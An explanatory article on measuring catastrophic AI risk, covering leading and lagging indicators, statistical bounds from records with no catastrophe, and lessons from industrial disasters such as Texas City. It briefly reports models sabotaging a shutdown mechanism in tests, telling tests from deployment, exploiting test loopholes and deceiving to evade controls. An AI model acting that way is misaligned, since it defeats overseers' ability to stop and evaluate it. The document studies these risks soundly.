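# Leading and Lagging Indicators of Catastrophic AI Risk

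## What leading and lagging indicators measure

Leading and lagging indicators are two kinds of measurement for judging whether a dangerous activity is getting safer. A lagging indicator counts harm or failure that has already occurred, such as deaths in a mine. A leading indicator should change before the harm occurs. For example, if more of a plant's fire alarms fail their tests, a serious fire becomes more likely, even if there hasn't been one yet. The terms are common in industrial safety. Governments, companies and international reviews now apply the same idea to artificial intelligence (AI), where the harm that worries them most has never happened, so any count of it is zero.

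Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Typical examples are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or a system that its operators can no longer stop. Definitions differ on how large the harm must be. California's SB 53 (2025), in the copy held by the policy archive AGORA, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) refers to several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. California's casualty figure and the survey's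 differ by a factor of 20,000. Anyone who claims that an indicator predicts catastrophe therefore has to specify the threshold, since several incidents could meet California's without a larger catastrophe following.

### Why AI has no thermometer

Climate policy can set targets for a single number, global temperature. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to keeping warming "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" (quoted on the website *numbers, not adjectives*). Temperature doesn't capture all climate risk, but scientific models connect it to other damage, so people who disagree about policy can at least argue over the same figure. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI lacks such a figure because nobody can list all the events that would need probabilities, which is a more basic problem than scarce data. The paper also warns of the "Lucretius problem",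 the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Analysts who rely only on lagging indicators have this problem because those indicators record what has already happened.

Some writers have tried to say what the missing number would be. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write it as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The two authors point out that neither term has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap between them. Even with units, the result would need interpreting, because a widening gap might still leave an adequate margin and a constant one might already be unsafe.

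The computing power used to train a model can be measured in operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends using it as a trigger for regulation because it is objective and allows early intervention, but acknowledges that it is an indirect proxy for risk. California's law also uses it, to identify models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the figure does not depend on a model's safeguards. Measuring the models directly is harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

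There is no direct measure of catastrophic AI risk, so it matters a great deal which partial signals people watch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Relying on lagging indicators tends to delay action, while leading indicators allow earlier action but may have little to do with the danger.

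### Three types of safety measure

The terms "leading" and "lagging" don't have consistent meanings. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) examined how they were used in two influential documents on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. The first, an expert panel's report following the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, called injuries and property damage "lagging", then gave the same label to leaks and failed alarms whether or not they hurt anyone. The second, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, covered three types of measure, which Hopkins separated and lettered: (A) safety activity, (B) failures found in testing and (C) failures in use. The guide classified these types one way in its formal definition, another way in its worked examples and a third way in its rule that leading indicators measure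 inputs while lagging ones measure outcomes. The table adds an AI example of each type.

| Type | At a plant | In AI | By the guide's definition | By its examples | By its input/outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety activity | Alarm tests done on schedule | Evaluations performed on new models | No label | Leading | Leading |
| B. Failures found in testing | Alarms that fail a test | A dangerous capability found in a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
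| C. Failures in use | Alarms that fail in operation | An agent acting without authorisation during real work | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from an American chemical industry body, calls the line between leading and lagging indicators indistinct and says it depends partly on how a company classifies its near misses. Hopkins saw little point in defining the terms precisely. Much of the difficulty arises because the same event can lag one thing and lead another. For example, if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) deletes a company's files without permission, the deletion is a lagging indicator for the company's permission system, which has already failed, and perhaps a leading indicator of something worse.

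The three types are more useful than the two labels because they differ in how much they reveal. Activity measures reveal the least. A plant can fall behind on inspections while all its equipment works, or inspect on time and find much of it broken. The governance index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists items under catastrophic risk such as the capacity for risk modelling, independent verification and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). These are all worth having, but scores on them could rise while the models grew more dangerous.

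Failures found in testing are closer to the danger. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether models would let a sealed-off computer environment shut down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer but did not end it for some models. This is a failed control, like a faulty alarm at a plant. A dangerous capability is a slightly different finding, since a model that can help design a pathogen has no broken part. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves. Evaluators who find one still have to check the safeguards, just as a plant inspector who finds a more explosive chemical in the tank still has to check the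 valves.

California's law makes a distinction very similar to the one between types B and C. Developers must report when a model uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This duty applies even if nobody is hurt, whereas the law's other reportable incidents all involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

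Hopkins considered failures in use the best of the three because each one got past some, but not all, of the barriers to a disaster. AI gives another reason to prefer them. A valve behaves the same way under inspection as in service, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A low count of type B failures may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the test was poor.

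### How far back to look

Failures in use are informative, but Hopkins argues that they can be too rare in a given period to produce a meaningful rate. Where years pass without a failure, neither a single failure nor a quiet year shows that safety has changed. He therefore recommends moving back along the chain of causes "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences".

How far from the harm one has to measure depends on how much of the world one looks at, which Hopkins calls a zoom effect. Deaths may be common enough across an industry to give a usable rate, but so rare at one site that managers there must count injuries or leaks instead. Hopkins also writes that Chinese coal mines were killing well over 10,000 miners a year, so there was no reason to move away from counting deaths. More safety audits would have been a step in the right direction, but if the death rate had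 stayed the same, nobody should have concluded that safety had improved.

Counting over a wider area does not help with AI catastrophes, because there have been none anywhere in the world. An observer following the rule then moves back one step at a time, first to smaller harms, then to failures in use that harmed nobody, then to failures found in testing. How far back to go depends on the hazard. Criminals already use AI in real cyberattacks, so failures in use may be frequent enough to count. A biological attack with AI help would be rare and prepared in secret, so the observer would have to rely mostly on tests and experiments. Each step back provides more events to count but requires another assumption about how those events lead to disaster.

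An event can deserve attention even if it is too rare to measure as a rate. An unusual cold-temperature incident preceded an explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, and managers should have treated it as a warning. Likewise, a single AI agent escaping its operators' control would call for an investigation.

### A pathway to catastrophe

Chin describes an AI risk as a hazard that leads to an event and then to its consequences. Sienicki and Sienicki add the later stages, in which damage spreads and attempts to intervene fail. Combined and simplified, these accounts form a chain of five links: capability, access or autonomy, safeguard failure, harm, and spread.

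Several of the indicators below come from *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a statement from the Singapore Conference on AI that calls for warning signs and thresholds set in advance.

| Link | In a biological attack | In a loss of control | Indicators that measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can help produce a pathogen | A model can plan and carry out long tasks | Training compute; tests for dangerous capabilities; length of task an agent can complete |
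| Access or autonomy | A malicious person gets to use the model | An operator lets the model act unsupervised | Trials of what people achieve with AI help; permissions that agents hold |
| Safeguard failure | The model gives help it should refuse | The agent gets round monitoring or shutdown | Safeguard tests; unauthorised actions in use |
| Harm | People fall ill | The agent damages systems or injures people | Incident counts; cyberattacks; impersonations and fake content; lawsuits |
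| Spread | Infection outruns containment | Damage reaches connected systems before anyone can intervene | People or systems affected; time to contain |

Some proposed indicators do not correspond to any single link in the chain. Expert testimony, forecasts and risk models are attempts to assess the whole chain at once. Activity measures, such as the number of evaluations performed, fall outside it. Job loss, which the Singapore statement also lists, belongs to a slower scenario in which AI displaces human labour until people lose the power to direct their own affairs. The five links describe this scenario poorly because it does not require any particular safeguard to fail on any particular day.

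For the faster pathways, no single row is enough, because the probability of catastrophe along a pathway is the product of the probabilities of its links, each conditional on the links before it. Suppose better models raise the chance that an attacker has adequate AI help from 0.2 to 0.4, while better safeguards cut the chance of getting past them from 0.1 to 0.02. The product of these two links falls from 0.02 to 0.008. If the other links hold steady, risk on this pathway falls by 60 per cent while the capability indicator doubles. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen with real ones, which is why some risk frameworks pair a key risk indicator for the danger with a key control indicator for the safeguards.

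### Five questions for any indicator

CCPS lists eleven qualities of a good safety metric, such as being repeatable, timely and auditable. These are sensible requirements for a plant, where engineers broadly know how accidents happen. For AI, five questions are the most useful for judging a metric.

1. **Which link does it measure?** A test of biological knowledge concerns capability. It leaves open who can use the model, whether the safeguards hold and whether an outbreak would spread. An indicator that matches no link is probably an activity measure.

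2. **Does it move before harm, and by how long?** Training compute is known before a model exists, while an incident count moves only after something has gone wrong. What matters is whether the lead time is longer than the response takes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a warning scale from 0 to 5, on which level 1 means that worrying behaviour has appeared only in research and level 4 includes widespread incidents in deployed systems and measurable harm. They caution that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, with too little time left to contain them.

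3. **Would it rise if use grew and risk did not?** If agents cause 40 incidents in 10 million runs one year and 80 in 20 million the next, the count has doubled and the rate has not moved. Dividing by exposure, meaning the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, separates the two. The raw count is not worthless, because more runs do mean more chances of disaster if each run carries some. That holds only for the kinds of incident that could lead to one. A flood of fake celebrity videos does not make a pandemic likelier.

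4. **How often does it miss, or raise false alarms?** Nobody can calculate this directly for a catastrophe that has never occurred. Successful prevention confuses matters further. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, the alarm may have been false or the safeguards may have worked. Researchers can check nearer targets, for instance whether high scores on hacking tests precede more real attacks.

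5. **Can it be gamed?** Once a measure has consequences, Hopkins warns, people have a reason to manage the measure instead of the danger. Activity measures are the easiest to manage. A company can double the number of staff it trains by shortening the course, and its managers can do so in good conscience, whereas understating a failure rate takes some dishonesty. California's law forbids AI developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a quick, undemanding evaluation involves no false statement. The pressure grows when a score can trigger costly duties, as it does under capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. And in AI the developer is not the only source of distortion, since models also exploit loopholes in the tests themselves.

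## What a record without a catastrophe can show

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths, but such a short record does little to show that the danger is small. Surgeons have the same problem with new operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded those who reported no deaths from keyhole surgery that a complication missing from one series of patients can still turn up later.

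### The bound from clear years

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year. Call it p, and suppose that one year's luck has no effect on the next. The chance of a clear year is 1 − p, so the chance of n clear years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clear run becomes. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which the run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening, and treat anything higher as ruled out:

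(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbots have been widely used for about four years without a catastrophe. If each year carried an independent 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of four years without one would be about 5 per cent (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). At the 95 per cent confidence level, the record is therefore compatible with an annual probability of up to about 53 per cent.

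| Clear years (n) | 95% upper bound on annual probability | Shortcut: 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The shortcut in the last column works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut when n is above 30. It takes about 299 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 1 per cent.

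The bound of 53 per cent marks where the record becomes serious evidence against a claimed annual risk. That does not make 53 per cent a likely value, since the value that best fits a record of zero catastrophes is zero. An annual risk of 16 per cent would be horrifying, but it would still produce four years without a catastrophe about half the time.

### Starting from a prior estimate

The bound uses only the number of years, but a Bayesian analysis also includes whatever else people know. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses an analyst's beliefs before they look at the record. For events that either happen or don't, a convenient prior is the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* more trials with no events, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

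An analyst who puts the annual risk at 1 per cent, as firmly as if there had been one catastrophe in 100 observed years, has a Beta(1, 99) prior. Four years without a catastrophe would change this to Beta(1, 103) and lower the mean only slightly, to 1/104, or 0.96 per cent. It would take 100 such years to halve the original estimate. A catastrophe in one of the four years would nearly double it, to 1.9 per cent.

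| Prior | Mean before | Mean after four clear years |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): every value equally likely | 50% | 17% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): most weight near 0 and 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 7.1% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.96% |

Statisticians often use the first two priors to express ignorance, but the two give different answers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that no prior is neutral when there are no events to count, and that analysts should use what they know. Its example is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The 3/n shortcut puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old rate. A prior centred on the old rate gives an upper limit of 0.11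 per cent from the same data.

That works because doctors had an older product with a measured rate. AI has no such predecessor, so the prior has to come from argument and expert judgement. People who disagreed about the risk in 2022 therefore have little reason to agree now just because four years have passed.

### When the system keeps changing

Even a drop from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent is too large, because both calculations treat every year as a repeat of the same experiment, but AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

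Engineers who assess self-driving cars have a milder version of this problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) points out that a software update, a retrained model or a move to another city makes the relevance of earlier failure-free driving uncertain. Assessors can still keep some of the value of that evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a joint prior for the failure rates before and after a change, which lets an assessor specify how closely the two are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier work that carries evidence across a change by assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for a software patch to a car, but a new AI model is an improvement mainly in capability, which is the first step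 in the pathway to catastrophe.

If each year's record is worth half as much as the following year's because the systems have changed, four years without a catastrophe count as only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 years, and the upper bound rises from 53 to 80 per cent. The sum never reaches 2, however long the record continues, so the bound never falls below 78 per cent.

Counting uses instead of years doesn't solve the problem either. If use doubles every year, the past four years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of exposure, and next year will contain 16. Even if the risk per unit stays constant, 15 units without a catastrophe are compatible with a 96 per cent chance of one in the next 16.

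The risk might also rise steeply near the end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an irreversible loss of human control with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month of the catastrophe given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 per cent. In this model, each step to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows adds some hazard, and a clear record with the previous system can't remove it.

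*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same measure to a period of very rapid AI progress. Its baseline assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over the whole period, with three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. On those assumptions, the world has a 71 per cent chance of reaching the last three months without a catastrophe, and if it does, it then faces a 65 per cent chance of one. Nobody has measured these quantities, but if the hazard has anything like this shape, a clear record is likely even shortly before the most dangerous months.

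The same difficulty would affect a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers whether governments could relax limits on AI development after a period without AI incidents. It treats such a period as weak evidence for relaxing them, because it is far from clear that safety under the limits would continue without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose.

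### Small losses and large ones

Smaller AI harms are frequent enough to count, but the counts are of limited help in estimating catastrophic risk. Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which total losses depend on how many events occur and how large each one is. Incident counts help estimate the number of events, but catastrophic risk depends on the extreme tail of the size distribution, where there may be no data at all.

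In two hypothetical worlds, half of all AI incidents cost more than $1 million. In the first, the chance of exceeding a given loss halves with every extra $1 million. In the second, the chance of exceeding a loss ten times as large is only ten times smaller, which makes the distribution heavy-tailed.

| Chance that an incident costs more than | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 50% |
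| $10 million | 0.1% | 5% |
| $1 billion | Effectively zero | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

In a world where losses from AI incidents are heavy-tailed, about one incident in 2,000 would cause at least $1 billion in damage, the property-damage threshold in California's law. In the other world, practically none would. The two worlds' early records could still look much the same, because even in the heavy-tailed world there is about a 36 per cent chance that none of the first 20 incidents would exceed $10 million.

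These distributions are invented, and nobody knows which kind AI losses follow. Carpenter and colleagues add that cyberattacks on power grids, biological attacks and other hazards may each have a different tail, and that the worst losses may grow over time. They divide possible events into events that people have observed, events that people have only imagined and events that nobody has imagined. A record contains only the first group, so they want underwriters to estimate losses for hypothetical scenarios as well.

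### Does survival count as evidence?

A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one to record it, so observers will always find a record without one, however great the danger was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate such risks. The paper is mostly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it lists AI among the human-made ones.

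The simplest model in *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) assumes that a disaster happens with probability P and that humanity survives it with probability Q. Among histories in which humanity survives, the share that contain a disaster is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, that share is 1/11, so survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The paper concludes that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly wipe out humanity. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) makes a similar argument about cosmic disasters and looks for a bound on the risk that this selection effect can't distort.

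Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning leaves out the evidence from humanity's survival. If disasters were that common and that deadly, humanity probably wouldn't have lasted so long. Consider an example with 11 periods and one disaster, which people survived, with Q still at 0.1. If P is 0.5, the chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 0.14 per cent. If P is 1/11, it is about 39 per cent. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a history with exactly one disaster favours the higher rate, but only by about 4 to 1. Together they favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, exactly the same ratio as for one head in 11 tosses of a coin with unknown bias.

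Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would exist whether or not life on Earth survived. She can obviously treat Earth's long survival as a sign of low risk. Thomas argues that a person on Earth who knows all the same facts should reach the same estimate, because being the human rather than the Martian is no further evidence about volcanoes. The argument depends on a disputed principle about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, and Thomas expects some readers to reject it.

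*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an online essay, tests the objection on the Cold War. Suppose humanity had either a 1 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of surviving the Cold War, and that both were equally plausible beforehand. Once people find that they have survived, two rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence both give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the higher chance. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, goes further and denies that observers raise any special problem, because the same uncertainty about selection can arise with any set of things.

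Thomas's argument seems stronger, since an estimate should use all the available evidence, including survival. But the answer matters less for AI than one might expect. The 53 per cent bound already counts survival fully as evidence, and it is still very weak. A disaster that killed a million people would also leave billions of others to record it, so this kind of selection would hardly affect the count.

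### Why nobody can validate an alarm directly

A leading indicator might do better than a record of zero, but someone would have to show that it works. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and a signal fires in 90 per cent of the years before a catastrophe and in 10 per cent of other years. This is what to expect over 1,000 such years:

| | Signal fires | Signal stays silent | Total |
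|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe follows | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No catastrophe follows | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Catastrophe follows 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8 per cent. The rest are false, even though the signal seems very accurate, because ordinary years are much more common than years before a catastrophe. For half the alarms to be true, the signal would have to fire in only about 0.9 per cent of ordinary years.

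The signal is still useful. An alarm raises the estimated risk from 1 per cent to 8 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. An 8 per cent chance of catastrophe would easily justify extra testing, and perhaps much more. But a government that expected a catastrophe to follow most alarms would soon stop trusting the signal.

It is harder to estimate the 90 and 10 per cent rates themselves. Years without a catastrophe can eventually show how often the signal fires when nothing follows, although four such years with no false alarms would still allow a false-alarm rate of up to 53 per cent. The 90 per cent can only be estimated from years that preceded catastrophes, and there aren't any. If the true figure were 10 per cent, the signal would be worthless, because it would fire equally often whether or not a catastrophe was coming, yet the record so far would look the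 same. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, it would take about 1,000 years to observe ten catastrophes to check the signal against.

Analysts cannot make up for missing data by assuming that a warning signal has a high false-alarm rate. Winkler and colleagues describe Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 negative results. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. Using the upper bound for the test's false-positive rate puts Casey's chance of having the disorder below 2 per cent, while using the best estimate puts it at 5.3 per cent. In the same way, an official who assumes a high false-alarm rate for an AI warning system to be cautious will underestimate the danger when it goes off.

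### Testing one link at a time

Industries with frequent accidents can check an indicator against the harm, for example by comparing injury rates with later deaths. With no AI catastrophe on record, researchers have to test separately each step that could lead to one. They can test the prediction that models that score well on biology questions also help novices do better in a laboratory, or that safeguards that resisted test attacks will resist real ones. Evidence can show either prediction to be wrong within months.

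*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that nuclear engineers use. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and an event tree works forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes. The paper also discusses an AI framework that divides a scenario into steps, estimates how each would go without AI, and then uses benchmarks and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes it. Researchers have applied this framework to nine models of cyber risk.

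Testing each step of an attack separately gives researchers more successes to count, because an attacker gets past any single step far more often than through all of them. Suppose an attack requires three steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, so 300 full attempts would most likely produce no successes. If researchers instead used the 300 trials to test each step 100 times, they would expect about ten successes per step, enough for a rough estimate of each success rate.

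Multiplying the success rates for each step in an attack is valid only if each rate is measured among people who can complete the earlier steps. Suppose one attacker in ten can make a pathogen with AI help, and one in ten can get past a model's safeguards. One attacker in 100 can do both if the two skills are unrelated, but one in ten can if the same people have both skills. A safeguard test with randomly chosen volunteers could therefore understate the risk tenfold. A better test would recruit people who had already shown they could do the laboratory work.

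Some links are also much easier to test than others. Past epidemics provide evidence about how a disease spreads, but Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. Researchers can use a sealed-off environment to test whether an agent evades a shutdown command, but they have no safe way to test whether people could regain control of an agent that had already spread through the world's computer networks.

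## How safety indicators performed in other fields

Unlike AI, other fields have had disasters, so researchers can check which measurements changed beforehand. Some indicators gave years of warning, but managers were often watching different ones.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's oil refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower without draining any. An instrument showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. Liquid burst out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes several years of warning signs.

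The refinery was very safe by the measure BP watched most closely, its recordable injury rate, which was a third of the industry average. This rate is the number of injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours of work (about a year's work for 100 people). In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a senior BP executive that the rate was the "best ever". Three workers died at the site that year, but deaths hardly affect the rate, because the official formula leaves them out and BP's version counted a death the same as an injury.

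The expert panel that reviewed BP's refineries after the explosion partly blamed the company's reliance on lagging indicators. Hopkins, in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, argues instead that the problem with the injury rate was the type of hazard it measured. Most workplace injuries come from personal hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with whether a plant can keep flammable liquid inside its pipes. The refinery's own figures show that the type of hazard an indicator measures is separate from whether it leads or lags.

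| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | 48,000 observations of workers' behaviour reported in 2004 | Recordable injury rate: a third of the industry average |
| Process safety | Share of required safety actions completed: 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 | Losses of containment (leaks and spills): 399 in 2002, 607 in 2004 |

Both measures in the bottom row got worse before the explosion. The leaks were a lagging indicator, since they had already happened, but they still warned of something much larger. They were also frequent enough to show a clear trend. If the true rate had stayed the same, the 1,006 leaks would have split about evenly between the two years, give or take 16. The 2004 count was 104 above an even split, which is far too many to be chance if the leaks were independent and the site recorded them consistently. The measures in the top row would have misled BP even if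 they had all been leading indicators.

The refinery had other warnings besides the leaks. A consultants' survey of 1,080 employees, completed two months before the explosion, found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's 2005 business plan, dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. According to the CSB, BP's refining executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The injury rate was therefore worse than no indicator, because it gave executives a reason to discount better evidence.

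Regulators also made the mistake of using injury rates to judge the risk of major accidents. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose many of its inspections by injury rate. From 1995 until the Texas City explosion, it carried out no planned, comprehensive process-safety inspections at oil refineries, although some state agencies did. OSHA had reason to know that low injury rates didn't rule out major accidents. After an explosion at a Phillips plant killed 23 people in 1989, it had reported that the petrochemical industry had lower injury rates than the rest of manufacturing. The mistake continued after Texas City. CSB's *Using Performance Indicators to Drive Improvement* (2012) describes a Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where an explosion killed seven people in 2010, a few weeks before an industry association was due to give the refinery a safety award.

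### Paying people to improve a number

BP also tied part of its refinery staff's bonus to the injury rate. Cost-cutting determined 50 per cent of the bonus and safety 10 per cent, and in 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. Hopkins notes that although three people died at the refinery in 2004, the injury rate improved so much that year that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce.

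Hopkins thinks the bonus lowered the reported injury rate. It is unclear how much of the drop came from fewer injuries, because the bonus rewarded a low count whether staff prevented injuries or hid them. The 2005 business plan listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". After a fire in 2004, BP's own investigators concluded that incentives at the refinery might encourage people to hide mistakes.

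Removing a measure from the bonus can also cause problems. Until 2003, the formula included the completion of safety actions, such as repairs that an audit had called for. The completion rate then fell, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. People focused on what affected their pay, which is why the expert panel wanted process safety in the bonus. But activity measures are easy to manipulate, so Hopkins prefers to reward low failure rates, particularly for equipment.

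Even an indicator that counts failures needs a careful definition. The expert panel wanted BP to count fires and listed nine kinds, including a short circuit in a 120-volt switch and a fire in a vehicle parked beside a unit, but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin. Similarly, an AI company that promised to reduce "unauthorised actions" by its agents could meet the target by narrowing the definition.

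### How much of an injury rate is chance?

The injury rate has a second weakness that honest reporting would not fix. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) examined the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the measure BP used, in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. Ten construction companies gave them monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years.

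Their first argument is mathematical. If every hour of work carries the same tiny chance of an injury, the number of injuries in a period follows a Poisson distribution. Where the average is λ, the probability of exactly N injuries is

P(N) = λ^N e^(−λ) / N!

A company with 100 workers that averages one injury a year has a 37 per cent chance of no injuries in any given year, a 37 per cent chance of one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. Its managers could win a prize one year and lose their bonuses the next even if the company's safety had not changed.

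Larger companies have the same problem to a lesser degree. Five injuries in a million hours, about a year's work for 500 people, give a rate of 1.0. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 2.34, so the true rate could be less than half or more than double that figure. Narrowing the interval to 0.95 to 1.05 would take about 300 million hours, or a year's work for 150,000 people. Companies still often report the rate to two decimal places.

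The second argument is that a company's past injury rates predict its later ones poorly. Hallowell and colleagues fitted statistical models to each company's records and tested their predictions. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials, so the researchers describe the rate as 96 to 98 per cent random. Reasonable predictions needed at least 100 months of data. The researchers also found no association between changes in the injury rate and deaths.

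"Random" may overstate this result, since a model can also fail because it is a poor model. The Poisson calculation is more convincing, and it shows that small changes in a small company's injury rate mean very little.

The study's figure of 3.26 trillion hours of work is almost certainly wrong. Over 15 years, that would require about 109 million full-time workers, more than half of all employed Americans, but the data cover only ten companies. The report's page of key takeaways mentions 17 years, which would still require 96 million. The peer-reviewed journal version with the same title (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) repeats the 3.26 trillion, and *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) still refers to more than 3 trillion. Someone probably wrote "trillion" instead of "billion". At 3.26 billion hours, the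 data would represent about 109,000 workers, or 11,000 per company.

The correction does not affect the Poisson argument, but it weakens the finding about deaths. US construction has roughly ten deaths a year per 100,000 workers. At that rate, about 160 deaths would occur in 3.26 billion hours of work, spread over 1,800 monthly company records. More than nine in ten of the records would contain no deaths, so a modest link between injuries and deaths could easily go undetected.

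### The injury pyramid

Many safety managers count minor injuries because they expect them to predict deaths. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance man who proposed in the 1930s that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. These ratios are usually drawn as a pyramid. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, identify two assumptions behind the pyramid, that less severe incidents outnumber more severe ones and that both have similar causes. The first is hard to dispute, but the value of minor injuries as a warning depends on the second.

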